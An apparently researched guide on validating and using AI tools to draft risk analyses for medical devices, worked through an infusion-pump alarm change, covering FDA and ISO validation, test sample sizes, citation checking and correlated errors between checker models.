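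Incident reports capture only a small part of what goes wrong, and a hospital process differs from a device, so 59% is not a measurement of H. But it shows why 0.85 may be too high. If H were 0.59 and nothing else changed, AI-first would find about 0.67 of the hazards, 8 percentage points more than the person alone. If reviewers are as passive as Siddique assumes, AI-first finds little more than the tool does, so whether it helps or hurts depends on whether the tool is better or worse than the people.

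The division of work between the tool and the team matters most to small companies. Sarchosoglou and colleagues list time, staffing and expertise among the obstacles to proactive risk analysis in radiotherapy, and a small device maker may have one engineer and no clinician on its staff. Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by German business groups in which 91% of respondents named certification costs as a reason for withdrawing devices from the EU market. Risk analysis is only part of that cost. Still, if a tool saves a small company a week of drafting, the company can spend some of the money saved on a few hours with an intensive-care nurse. The nurse would probably improve the analysis more than another revision of the table would.

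A tool can also be more consistent than a person, who may get bored working through every combination on a list. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool for systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe actions and commands as well as broken parts. For each action, the software creates four slots, and the language model must fill each one or explain why it does not apply. For the action "sound the occlusion alarm", the slots would cover an alarm that never comes, one that comes without a blockage, one that comes too late and one that stops too soon.

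The third slot covers the 24-minute delay, which an engineer thinking only about broken alarms might miss. But the language model also writes the list of actions. If it leaves out "nurse opens the clamp", the software creates no slots for that action, but the table still looks complete. A person should check the list of actions before the tool fills in the rest.

### What people add when the tool is better

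Language models are improving quickly, and some may already exceed the break-even point of 0.84 for the share of hazards they find, but nobody can tell without a published figure. Tetteh and colleagues found indirect evidence of progress when they asked language models to work out safety rules for the analysis tool from its design. A strong pair of models recovered 18 of 21 rules for the analysis and all 8 for managing the tool, while a weaker pair recovered 12 and 3. That test concerned software for writing risk analyses, so it is weak evidence of how well models would do on infusion pumps.

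In Siddique's model, AI-first starts to outperform human-first when A reaches about 0.91. Above that point, human-first loses more from people rejecting good suggestions than it gains from their independent thinking. A company with good evidence that its tool had reached this level could reasonably argue for AI-first. The evidence would have to come from similar devices, since a tool that does well on glucose meters may do much worse on pumps.

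Better tools may also make reviewers less careful. In a recruitment experiment described by Harvard, people with a more accurate AI worked faster and delegated more. Less careful review would lower r, but it would barely change the break-even point, which is 0.85 even if reviewers find nothing.

Even with a tool that finds 95% of hazards, it is worthwhile for a specialist to spend half an hour listing hazards before opening the draft. On a pump with 100 hazards, the tool would miss 5, and a reviewer with an r of 0.1 would usually find none of them. A specialist who had written a separate list first might find 4, if the specialist's blind spots differed from the tool's.

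People can also supply facts that the company has never written down. An engineer may remember that a supplier recently changed the tubing, which affects how much fluid it stores under pressure. A nurse may know that staff on one ward open a blocked clamp before disconnecting the line. Siddique goes further, arguing that experience and judgement are not mainly a matter of information, so retrieval can't supply them. That seems too strong, because complaint records and interviews can pass on a good deal of experience. But somebody has to collect that information before the tool can use it.

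However good the tool is, the company has to decide which risks are acceptable and answer for that decision. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. It also acknowledges in its standard that patients, doctors, companies and governments can value the same risk differently. A language model can summarise those views for the people making the decision.

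### Who must be in the room

Four kinds of knowledge are essential for the pump's alarm change:

- **Clinical:** An intensive-care nurse or doctor who uses pumps at very low flow rates can describe what happens to a patient after 24 minutes without the drug. A clinician who has only used the pump for routine fluids may not know.
- **Engineering:** Someone who understands the alarm software and the tubing can explain why the delay depends on flow rate and why fluid builds up behind the clamp.
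- **Usability:** A specialist in how people use devices can judge why clamps stay shut, whether nurses will hear the alarm and what they do first when it sounds.
- **Quality:** A quality specialist keeps the definitions consistent, makes sure the team follows its plan and records disagreements.

A complaints specialist should provide the data for P1, the chance that the hazardous situation arises, and attend when the team discusses it. The guidance republished by the Bureau of Indian Standards also lists manufacturing, supply-chain, regulatory and service staff among those who may take part. They need not attend every meeting. A supply-chain manager may have little to contribute to a discussion of the alarm threshold, but would be important if the tubing supplier changed.

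In a small company, one person can fill two roles if they are qualified for both. However, an engineer who has only read about intensive care cannot replace someone who has worked in it. The company can hire a clinician for the parts of the analysis that need one, but should give that person time to list hazards before seeing the AI's draft.

Emailing the finished table out for comments is a poor substitute for a meeting. Shebl and colleagues emailed 56 healthcare professionals to ask for comments on the hospital teams' analysis, and only three replied. One of the three noticed that the teams had left out failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's weight and age.

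Working separately before the meeting helps with ratings as well as hazards. In the British lung study, individuals' scores for half of the 34 failures differed by more than 5 points on at least one ten-point scale. The team discussed those differences before agreeing on final scores. If everyone had started from the same AI-generated scores, some of those disagreements might not have appeared.

### Who does what for the pump

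Siddique sensibly recommends choosing an arrangement for each activity instead of one for the whole project. For the pump, the independent arrangement suits the hazard list. Each specialist spends half an hour listing hazardous situations while the tool prepares its own draft. The quality specialist merges the lists, and the team then gives the merged list to the tool and asks what is missing. This second step adds a human-first check, and running the tool again takes little effort compared with the specialists' work.

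The other tasks need different arrangements, as the following table shows.

| Task | Tool, person or both | How it works for the pump | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Person | The team includes low-flow infusions and what happens after a blockage clears; the tool may tidy the wording | If the scope excludes a situation, nobody will look for its hazards |
| Hazard list | Both, separately at first | The specialists and the tool make their own lists before the quality specialist merges them | They may miss different hazards, and reading the draft first can narrow the search |
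| Causes | Both | The tool searches requirements, tests and complaints for reasons the alarm could be late; the engineer checks them against the design | The tool can read many documents quickly, but a plausible cause may not apply to this pump |
| Severity | Person | The clinician rates the harm from 24 minutes without the drug | The answer depends on the patient and the drug, and language models score risks poorly |
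| Probability | Person, using data the tool collects | The tool finds complaints about shut clamps; the complaints specialist estimates P1 and the clinician estimates P2, the chance that harm follows | A number generated without data is a guess |
| Controls | Both | The tool suggests options and possible tests; the engineer and usability specialist choose among them and check for new false alarms | Extra suggestions are cheap, but the tool may rely too much on instructions to nurses |
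| Acceptability | Person | Management sets the limits beforehand, and authorised staff judge the remaining risk | This is a decision about values for which the manufacturer is responsible |
| Cross-references | Tool, with a human check | The tool links the alarm requirement to its hazard, control and test; a person opens the documents behind the serious risks | The work is repetitive, but a false link can make an untested control look tested |
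| Formatting | Tool, with a human check | The tool applies the template and numbers the rows; the quality specialist checks that no row has disappeared or changed meaning | The work needs little safety judgement unless the tool alters the content |

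## Validating the drafting tool for its intended use

A device maker has to validate its AI drafting tool because the tool does part of the quality system's work. Greenlight Guru's *Understanding the New Requirements for QMS Software Validation in ISO 13485:2016* quotes clause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485, which requires the company to have a written validation procedure, validate the software before first use and, as appropriate, validate it again after changes to the software or its application. The effort must be proportionate to the risk of using the software, and the company must keep records. Part 820 makes these requirements binding in the United States.

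Whether a company must validate software depends on what staff use it for. FDA does not require validation of general business software such as email, so staff can write letters with a chatbot that the company has not validated. But when an engineer asks the same chatbot to list a pump's hazards, the chatbot is automating part of risk management, and the company must validate it. ISO's *Medical device software* (2017), a technical report on validating quality-system software, advises companies to treat borderline software as in scope for validation.

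### The steps in FDA's guidance

FDA issued the current version of its software assurance guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing one from September 2025. The guidance covers AI tools, and in it FDA asks for no more effort than the risk requires.

The company begins with the intended use of each function. ISO suggests asking who uses the software, where, when, how and why, and points out that nobody can validate software for a use that nobody has defined. Suppose the pump maker is considering two uses, which match the AI-first and independent arrangements:

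- **Use A:** The tool writes the hazard list for a software change, and specialists correct it.
- **Use B:** The tool writes a hazard list, and the team merges it with lists that three specialists have already made.

The choice affects what counts as a failure. Under use A, a draft that omits the row about the opened clamp has failed, because the team relies on the draft for the list. Under use B, the same draft is less useful than it should be, but the specialists still have their own lists. Calling the tool a "brainstorming aid" doesn't solve this problem if the company's engineers start from the draft.

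Next, the company lists the tool's reasonably foreseeable failures, including unlikely ones. FDA gives the example of a power cut. For a drafting tool, the list should include invented sources, superseded requirements and missing hazards. Researchers have described all three. This analysis is separate from the pump's own risk analysis under ISO 14971.

The company then decides whether each failure poses a high process risk. FDA defines the risk as high if the failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. If the risk is high, the company matches its testing to the possible harm to patients, and otherwise to the possible damage to production or the quality system.

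Finally, the company chooses its assurance activities and records the results. For lower risks, it might use unscripted testing, in which an experienced person works without written steps and tries to make the software fail. For high risks, FDA suggests considering scripted testing, with written cases and expected results, or a mixture of the two.

### FDA's examples and the pump team's tool

Two of FDA's examples differ only in whether a person checks the software's work. In both, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, that person should reject a wrong delivery, so the process risk is intermediate. If the software does the checking too, the risk is high.

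In another example, software analyses quality data from several databases. FDA rates its data connections as high risk because a bad connection can hide a quality trend and, in some cases, compromise safety. A drafting tool that searches complaints has the same weakness, because if the search misses the complaints about late alarms, nothing in the draft will show that they exist.

FDA also gives a high rating to a prompt for staff to consider whether they need to correct or recall a product already on the market. A person still makes that decision, but if the prompt doesn't appear, staff may not think to make it. Of FDA's examples, this is probably the closest to a hazard missing from an AI-drafted risk analysis.

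None of the worked examples covers generative AI, so the pump team has to reason from examples of more predictable software. The classifications below are one reasonable application of the method.

| Function | Foreseeable failure | Process risk | Main assurance activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching requirements, tests and complaints | The search returns a superseded alarm requirement | High | Repeated scripted searches with known answers |
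| Listing hazards and causes | The draft omits the dose released when the nurse opens the clamp | High, unless the company can show that its people find what the tool misses | A test on past analyses |
| Suggesting controls | The tool suggests only instructions to nurses | Not high if specialists develop their own options too | Unscripted testing by an engineer and a usability specialist |
| Rating severity and probability | The tool invents a probability | High if anyone relies on it | Switch the function off and check that the columns stay blank |
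| Linking hazards, controls and tests | A link points to a test that never measured the alarm delay at low flow | High if nobody opens the test report | Automatic checks of every link, plus human checks for serious risks |
| Formatting | A row disappears | Not high if other software compares the table before and after | Automatic comparison |
| Help menu | The instructions are unclear | Not high | Supplier assessment and installation checks |

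Ordinary software can make some of these checks every time the tool runs, such as confirming that a cited document exists, that the version is current and that the quoted passage appears in it. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, used this approach for part of an aircraft wing. An AI wrote a program defining the part's shape, and the program entered the analysis only after passing 23 fixed checks. Such checks work regardless of how the AI produced the output, but they cover only what someone has specified. For example, a valid link to a current test report does not show that the test was the right one.

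### How much credit the human check deserves

The pump team wants to rate hazard drafting as an intermediate risk because specialists review every draft. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026), a paper on AI in systems engineering, supports this rating by arguing that safety-critical industries already accept tools with uncertified inner workings if qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. ISO also allows controls outside the software to reduce the amount of testing.

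However, the comparison with the materials check is weak. A person checking materials can compare the delivery with a specification, and the ordering software does not make that check harder. Someone reviewing a drafted hazard list has no complete list to compare it with, and automation bias may make them search less than they would have without the draft. The company would then be lowering the tool's risk rating because of a check that the tool weakens.

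The signatures on an analysis look the same whether reviewers found most of the missing hazards or almost none. As Tan puts it, human acceptance gives authority to an output but does not show that the output is correct.

FDA's wording allows for this concern. Its examples of high-risk software include functions that determine, with "limited or no additional human awareness or review", whether a product or process is acceptable. Quickly reading a finished table could reasonably count as limited review.

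The company can measure how well its own staff find omissions. It removes known hazards from drafts of past analyses and gives the edited drafts to reviewers who did not work on those projects. Similar specialists analyse the same changes without a draft. If reviewers find 24 of 30 removed hazards, the observed rate is 80%, but with so few items the 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate is only about 64%. If the specialists without a draft find 27 of the same 30, the draft may be reducing the team's ability to find hazards.

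Good results would justify credit for the review arrangement and review time that the company tested. Without such results, the company should treat hazard drafting as high risk. It could still use the tool, but would need to test it more thoroughly, which it should probably want to do anyway for software that helps decide which hazards its engineers consider.

### Designing the test

The company's own unpublished past changes make the best test cases, but the tool may find the finished analyses in the company's document store and copy them. To prevent this, the tester has to hide each finished analysis, its later versions and everything written after the original change. The team should also set aside some cases that nobody uses while adjusting the prompts.

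At least two experts then prepare a reference list of hazards for each case, without seeing the tool's output. They start with the original analysis and add any hazards that later complaints and design corrections revealed. If the tool finds a real hazard that the experts overlooked, they should add it to the list for the next test, but that finding should not offset a hazard that the tool missed.

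The team also needs a rule for what counts as a match. "The alarm may sound late" should not match the pump's low-flow hazard unless the row mentions the low flow rate. Two people can judge the matches independently. A second language model can help sort them, but agreement between the two models is weak evidence. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between models from different companies.

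Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, the team should run each case several times. FDA includes repeatability testing in its high-risk examples. Suppose a tool finds a particular hazard in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that all five runs find the hazard is 33% (0.8⁵), but the chance that at least one does is 99.97%. If engineers will run the tool once per change, the team has to score each run separately. If the team wants to score the combined results of five runs, the written procedure has to require five runs.

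The team sets its acceptance limits before seeing any results. For use A, the pump maker might choose 12 past alarm changes with 120 hazards on the reference lists, 30 of them critical. It decides that every run must find all 30 critical hazards and at least 90% of the total. Three runs find 112, 110 and 113 hazards, which meets the 90% limit each time, but the tool fails because one run omits a critical hazard, the dose released by the opened clamp.

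The company can improve the search or the prompt and test again on fresh cases. It can also consider use B, where a lower limit may be reasonable because the specialists make their own lists. But it has to justify that limit and run a new test, because counting the failed result as a pass for use B would defeat the purpose of setting limits beforehand.

### How many items a test needs

A clean result from a small sample proves little. If 5% of the tool's items are faulty, the chance of finding no fault in n independent items is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 59:

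0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

Testing 59 items without a failure supports a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence. This means that a tool with a failure rate of 5% or more would pass such a test less than 5% of the time, not that the tool has a 95% chance of being good.

Stricter claims need many more items. By Tan's calculation, it takes 299 items without a failure to support a rate below 1%, and 2,995 to support a rate below 0.1%. A company that allows for a few failures also needs a larger sample. For the same 5% limit, it needs 93 items if it allows one failure and 124 if it allows two.

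Good tools are more likely to pass with the larger samples. A tool with a true failure rate of 1% has a 55% chance of passing a 59-item test that allows no failures, and a 76% chance of passing a 93-item test that allows one. The company has to choose the plan beforehand, because adding items after a failure until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence false.

All of these figures assume that the items are independent and resemble the tool's future work. Fifty-nine rows from one pump draft are not independent, because one superseded requirement could cause errors in a dozen of them. Fifty-nine runs of one case are not independent either. The safest approach is to count each whole analysis as one item. If a company tests 10 past analyses and finds no serious failure in any of them, the result supports only the claim that the failure rate per analysis is about 26% or less.

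Many small companies have no more than 10 suitable cases, so their tests can expose a bad tool but can't show that a tool is very reliable. Tan does not allow statistical acceptance where no meaningful population of similar tasks exists, and otherwise leaves acceptance to an authorised person. This is sensible for an unusual new pump, because a tool's success on a dozen alarm changes is weak evidence that it can handle a pump that works in a completely different way.

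### Unsupported claims and omissions need separate tests

To test for unsupported claims, the team samples rows from the drafts and checks each one against its source. The sample can contain only rows that the tool wrote, so this test cannot detect omitted hazards. All 59 sampled rows could have good evidence even if the drafts omitted a quarter of the hazards on the reference lists.

An empty draft is the extreme case, because it contains no unsupported claims. Tan addresses a similar problem in systems that accept only some of an AI's outputs. A system that accepts nothing makes no mistakes, so Tan requires a minimum acceptance rate as well as a maximum error rate.

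To test for omissions, the team has to start from the reference list and look for each hazard in the draft. Finding all 30 critical hazards in the pump test would support the claim that the tool omits fewer than about 9.5% of critical hazards like those on the list. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the 30 hazards come from only 12 projects and may not be independent. It also does not cover hazards that the experts failed to list.

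Improving one of the two results can worsen the other. Prompting the tool to write only rows with a cited source will probably reduce unsupported claims, but it may also cause the tool to omit a real hazard that no company document mentions. The team should therefore measure both results after every change to the prompt.

### Suppliers and confidential data

A company that buys a drafting tool often depends on both the tool's vendor and the developer of the language model inside it. A small pump maker is unlikely to get permission to inspect a large AI developer. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*, a law firm's summary of the September 2025 version, notes that on-site audits are optional and that a company can use other evidence.

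FDA suggests reviewing a vendor's certifications, development practices, security and control of data. The vendor's own validation may be enough for some lower-risk functions, but it is not enough for hazard drafting, because the vendor has not tested the tool on this company's pumps, documents and prompts. A security certificate is evidence that the vendor protects data, but it does not show whether the tool misses hazards.

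The pump maker should get written answers to at least these questions:

- Which model and version does the tool use, and can the company keep that version?
- How much notice will the vendor give before changing the model, the built-in instructions or the search?
- Who can read the company's prompts and documents, where does the vendor store them, and when does it delete them?
- Will the vendor or the model's developer train on them?

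Risk files contain unreleased designs, and complaints can contain patients' names and medical details. The company should remove identifying details before the tool searches the complaints but keep the drug, flow rate and sequence of events, which the analysis needs. The ban on training also protects the test, because the company's past analyses cannot serve as unseen cases for a new model if a developer has trained it on them.

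In FDA's example of an online project-management system, the service agreement covers security, data integrity, privacy, availability, change management and business continuity. Business continuity is also relevant to the drafting tool, because the pump maker still has to assess an urgent alarm change if the drafting service is down.

### Model versions and revalidation

A validation result applies only to the version the company tested. ISO calls for a formal release step to confirm that the software in use matches the software assessed. For a drafting tool, the company has to record the model's exact version, the built-in instructions, the prompt template and the search settings. A product name is not enough, because a vendor can replace the model without changing the name.

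Fixing the model version prevents unannounced changes, although the output can still vary from run to run. It is only a temporary solution, because developers retire old models and new ones are often better. A company should not keep a weaker model for years just to avoid retesting. It can store its test cases and automate most of the comparison, so that testing a new version takes days instead of months.

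In FDA's online-system example, the vendor describes each automatic update and reports its own test results. The manufacturer then assesses how the update affects its intended use, tests what the update could affect and records the result. If an update introduces a new language model, the company should repeat the full hazard test, because a vendor's summary can't show which pump hazards the tool will now omit.

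An average score can hide the loss of a critical hazard. For example, a new model might raise coverage of the reference hazards from 88% to 93% but no longer find the opened clamp. The team should compare the two versions hazard by hazard and investigate every critical hazard that the old one found and the new one missed.

| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the language model | Repeat the full test before using the new version |
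| Someone changes the prompt or built-in instructions | Repeat the tests for unsupported claims and omissions |
| The vendor changes how the search works | Repeat the search tests and a sample of hazard tests |
| The company uses the tool for a new kind of device | Test it on cases for that device |
| Specialists stop making their own lists first | Reassess the process risk and validate the new use |
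| Reviewers keep finding the same omission | Investigate, and limit the tool's use if necessary |
| The vendor changes only the screen colours | Record the assessment; no hazard test is necessary |

The change to the specialists' routine is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. But clause 4.1.6 covers changes to the software's application, and ISO's assessment of changes includes their effect on existing risk controls. If a manager cancels the half hour in which specialists make their own lists, the company has switched from use B to use A, and the tool failed its test for use A.

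FDA says that makers of class III devices with premarket approval should generally submit a 30-day notice for a change to quality-system software if the change may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The underlying rule concerns manufacturing methods, so it may not cover a drafting tool, and a company in doubt should ask FDA. The rule does not apply to the pump in this example, which is a class II device.

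### What goes in the validation record

FDA recommends recording the intended use, the risk decision, the tests, any problems, the conclusion, and who did the work and when. A high-risk function also needs a detailed test protocol, a result for each case and an authorised signature. FDA prefers existing digital logs to printed screenshots, though its rules on electronic records generally apply to digital validation evidence.

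After a new test, the pump maker's record for use B might contain these entries:

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Draft a hazard list for software changes to infusion pumps, to merge with lists that three specialists have already made |
| Process risk | High for document search; intermediate for hazard suggestions, because the specialists make their lists without the draft |
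| Version | Exact model version, prompt template 4, search settings 2 |
| Test | 12 new past changes, three runs each, with limits that the quality manager approved beforehand |
| Problem | One run retrieved a superseded alarm requirement |
| Resolution | The search now excludes superseded documents; the team repeated all the search tests and they passed |
| Conclusion | Acceptable for use B; not acceptable for use A or for rating risks |
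| People and dates | Names of the testers, reference experts and approver, with dates |

The problem and its resolution belong in the record even though the final result was a pass. If an old requirement turns up in a draft a year later, the team can see that this has happened before and check whether the search still excludes superseded documents.

### ISO/TR 80002-2 and the draft ISO/IEC TS 22440-1

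ISO published the technical report on quality-system software, ISO/TR 80002-2, in June 2017, and it is still current. AAMI's *Medical device software* (2017) is the US adoption, with identical text. Both are voluntary.

The technical report adds detail to FDA's method by separating two risk analyses. The team first asks what happens if the whole process fails, and the answer determines how much documentation and scrutiny the validation needs. The team then asks how the software could fail and chooses tests based on the answer. For the pump, the process fails if the company releases the new alarm threshold without recognising the delay at low flow. The tool could contribute by omitting the row or retrieving the wrong requirement, and each failure needs a different test. The report also covers maintenance and retirement, but it predates tools that can write a risk analysis.

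ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, a planned technical specification on AI and functional safety, may be more specific. Functional safety concerns systems that must act correctly to prevent harm. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the specification will cover the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. This could include drafting an analysis for the pump's alarm, though the scope does not expressly mention risk analysis.

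The specification still seems to be in development, so a company can't yet claim to conform to a final text. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* dates the project's registration to May 2024, and Siddique cites a 2026 committee draft with an annex on AI-based software tools. The forerunner, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2024), is a published report that also covers the use of AI to develop safety functions.

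Siddique objects that the draft annex and existing rules for qualifying tools classify outputs as correct or incorrect and then focus on whether people can catch the errors. Under these rules, a plausible but incomplete hazard list does not count as a malfunction, even if it stops reviewers from thinking of what is missing. Siddique therefore wants companies to qualify the whole workflow instead of the tool alone.

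A company can easily address the first part of this objection by defining a missing critical hazard as a failure and testing for it. The effect on people is harder to address because it depends on how each company organises the work. Only a test that includes the specialists, like the one with removed hazards, can reveal that effect.

Siddique also suspects that the effect changes over time, as reviewers learn to compensate for the tool's gaps and later become complacent. Nobody has tested this in safety engineering, but it is plausible enough that the pump maker should repeat the reviewer test periodically, perhaps once a year, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

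## Producing a draft that reviewers can check

Even a validated drafting tool will write a poor draft if engineers give it outdated documents or don't specify which device and use to analyse. In August 2026, Gangopadhyay and colleagues at the German research organisation Fraunhofer proposed a procedure for the steps before human review. Staff collect the documents and define the scope, the tool generates entries, and automatic checks flag the doubtful ones for the reviewers.

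### Documents and scope

The documents include requirements, design files, test reports, complaints and the existing risk management file. The company records the identity, version, source, date and type of each one, so that reviewers can trace every entry to the exact text that supports it. For the pump, the old alarm requirement gives a delay of 12 minutes at 1 mL per hour, and the current one gives 24 minutes. The tool needs both versions to work out the effect of the change, so an engineer should supply the old one separately and label it as superseded. The engineer should also list what is missing, such as a test of the alarm at low flow.

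The team then writes down the function under analysis, the system boundary, the intended use, the users, the patients, the use environment and the analysis method. Gangopadhyay and colleagues don't expect one method to suit every analysis. FMEA suits a pressure sensor failure, while systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits an alarm that works as specified but sounds too late.

A loose scope produces irrelevant rows. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and a list of hazards, some of which came from other systems, such as a satellite that fails to collect data. Of the model's 50 accident scenarios, 22 were linked to hazards from those other systems. The graders still marked all 22 as correct and useful. A pump team that leaves another product's hazards in the prompt could get the same result, and its reviewers might not object either.

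### The source-linked safety item

Gangopadhyay and colleagues want the tool to store each proposed entry as a source-linked safety item with at least the fields below. The pump entries adapt their example of a delayed occlusion alarm and use illustrative figures.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Item ID | A fixed reference | HS-1 |
| Item type | Hazard, hazardous situation, risk control, review question and so on | Hazardous situation |
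| Device link | The function, part or use concerned | Occlusion detection and alarm |
| Source evidence | Documents with their versions | Alarm requirement, version 7; earlier FMEA row on occlusion; test report on alarm delay; complaint about a late alarm |
| Generated statement | The proposed entry | At 1 mL per hour, the alarm sounds 24 minutes after a shut clamp stops the flow, and a patient who depends on the drug receives none in that time |
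| Rationale | Why the tool proposed it | The new threshold lets the tube take up 0.4 mL before the alarm, and 0.4 mL ÷ 1 mL per hour = 24 minutes |
| Assumptions | Conditions that an expert must check | Nurses rely on the pump's alarm as the main sign of a blockage |
| Uncertainty flags | Weak sources, conflicts, possible duplicates | The test report covers only 100 mL per hour; possible duplicate of the earlier FMEA row |
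| Reviewer decision | Accept, reject, edit, merge or split | Blank until review |
| Reviewer justification | A short reason for the decision | Blank until review |
| Change history | Later changes and renewed approvals | Created for the alarm-threshold change |

A company should avoid copying one weakness in the original example. Its statement mentions a delayed alarm and a patient who gets too little of the drug, but the low flow rate appears only in the rationale and uncertainty flags. A reviewer who reads only the column of statements would miss the condition that makes the delay dangerous.

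The source field also needs more detail than the example gives. Four documents support the pump item as a whole, but none of them shows that nurses rely on the alarm. If the tool links each claim to its own passage, reviewers can see that the claim about the alarm has no support.

The framework is a proposal, and its authors reported no evaluation. They plan to test it in MedSafe, a project of three Fraunhofer institutes to help small manufacturers and research institutes produce safety documents. Fraunhofer IESE's *Project "MedSafe"* and Fraunhofer IMTE's *MedSafe* describe the project's aims and partners but give no results, and none seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

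The planned evaluation would compare prompting alone, retrieval, and the full framework with its checks and expert review. Any advantage of the full framework could come from the experts unless they also review the drafts from the other two. The plan sensibly does not count listing more hazards as success unless the draft is also better supported or easier to review.

### Duplicate rows

The simplest automatic check for duplicates counts shared words. Tetteh and colleagues ignore common words such as "at", divide the number of words two entries share by the number of different words in both, and treat a score above 0.4 as a match. The rule can fail in both directions:

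| Pair of pump rows | Shared ÷ different words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Occlusion alarm late at low flow" and "Occlusion alarm early at low flow" | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 | Match, although the rows describe opposite faults |
| "Occlusion alarm late at low flow" and "Delayed blockage alert at 1 mL per hour" | 0 | No match, although the rows describe the same fault |

Tetteh and colleagues compared analyses of the same system written by different models, and matched 20% of hazards by shared words and 71% by meaning. They treat 71% as an upper limit because rows with similar meanings are not always duplicates.

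The tool should therefore flag possible duplicates and leave the merging to a person. In the example from Gangopadhyay and colleagues, the reviewer merges the late-alarm item with an existing one on occlusion but notes that the changed timing adds a new cause. Software that automatically deleted the late-alarm item as a duplicate would have lost that cause, which was the only new information in the item.

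### Sources that do not support the row

Software can easily check that a cited document is current, but not that it supports the row that cites it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains that a model can write a statement from what it learned in training and then attach a citation that merely looks plausible. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of biomedical research questions, one AI judge estimated that 11% of the citations to real papers did not support the claim, and another estimated 16%.

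A second model can compare each row with its cited passage, but the result depends heavily on how strict that model is. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. A vendor's claim that only 3% of its tool's citations lack support therefore means little unless the vendor names the checker.

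The choice of checker also determines how much work reviewers get. Suppose a set of pump drafts contains 200 citations, of which 20 are unsupported. At the error rates Goo and colleagues measured on scientific claims that people had labelled, their most lenient and strictest checkers would give these results:

| Checker | Unsupported citations flagged | Good citations flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
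| Lenient | 11 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 29 |
| Strict | 19 of 20 | 135 of 180 | 154 |

The strict checker misses only one bad citation, but reviewers who find that most flags are false may stop reading them, as nurses stop responding to a pump that alarms too often.

A company can use its own past errors to set how strict the checker is. In the method Goo and colleagues describe, people first collect, say, 50 citations that they have judged unsupported. The checker scores how well each source seems to support its row. To catch at least 90% of such errors on average, the company flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 46th lowest of the 50 (51 × 0.9, rounded up). The guarantee holds only if future errors resemble the collected ones, so the company needs new examples when it starts using the tool for another kind of device.

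Sources can also contradict a row or each other. If the requirement implies a delay of 24 minutes and a complaint describes 40, the tool should show both figures and flag the conflict. The complaint may be wrong, or it may be the first sign that the pump does not behave as specified.

More citations do not solve these problems. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research in which people found text with more citations more credible, whether or not the citations supported it. It is better to show the one passage that supports each claim beside the row than to list six documents at the end of the row.

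### Disagreement between runs and models

Running the tool several times, or with several models, shows which entries vary. If three runs put the alarm delay at 24 minutes and two put it at 12, some runs probably used an old version of the requirement. Flagging the entry prompts the reviewer to check the version.

Rows that are missing from some runs need different treatment. Suppose only one run in five includes a row for the dose released when the nurse opens the clamp. A majority vote would delete that row, although a rare suggestion may be what the team needs. The tool should keep the row and record how often it appeared.

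Tetteh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash analyse an infusion pump three times, and it listed 120 unsafe actions every time. Such agreement between runs is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, because a model can leave out the same hazard in every run.

### A second model that argues against the draft

Another check is to have a second model generate objections to each entry. Safety engineers call these doubts or counter-arguments defeaters. For example, if a pump entry relies on a nurse seeing the blood pressure fall on another monitor, one objection might be that some wards don't monitor blood pressure continuously. The objection doesn't prove the entry wrong, but it helps the reviewer decide what evidence to look for.

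*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each objection, the assumption behind it, its severity and the reason for any dismissal. It also warns about superficial objections that only inflate confidence. A draft looks well tested after withstanding ten easy objections, even if nobody raised the hard one.

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) prompts a model to criticise a safety argument, but lets it skip the search for defeaters if it sees no issues and explain why the argument is perfect instead. A safer prompt for a risk analysis would ask the critic for the best objection to each row and the document that could settle it. The prompt should also let the critic answer that it found no objection, since a model that must always object will invent objections.

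A critic that reviews the draft row by row can miss the opened clamp because the draft has no row about it. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites a similar warning by Graydon that generic searches for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. The team can also give the second model the pump documents without the draft, ask it for its own hazard list, and compare that list with the draft.

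### Why the second model may have the same blind spots

Two models catch more errors than one only to the extent that they make different errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

Both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 false rows and each model accepts 20 of them. If their errors were independent, both models would accept the same 4 rows. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, which would raise that number to about 10. Between models from different families, the correlation was 0.26,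 which would raise it to about 8.

Buying the second model from another company therefore helps only a little. In the same tests, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. Under another method of reading the models' judgements, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Using more accurate models helps more. If each model accepted only 10 of the 100 false rows, about 4 would get past both, even at a correlation of 0.36.

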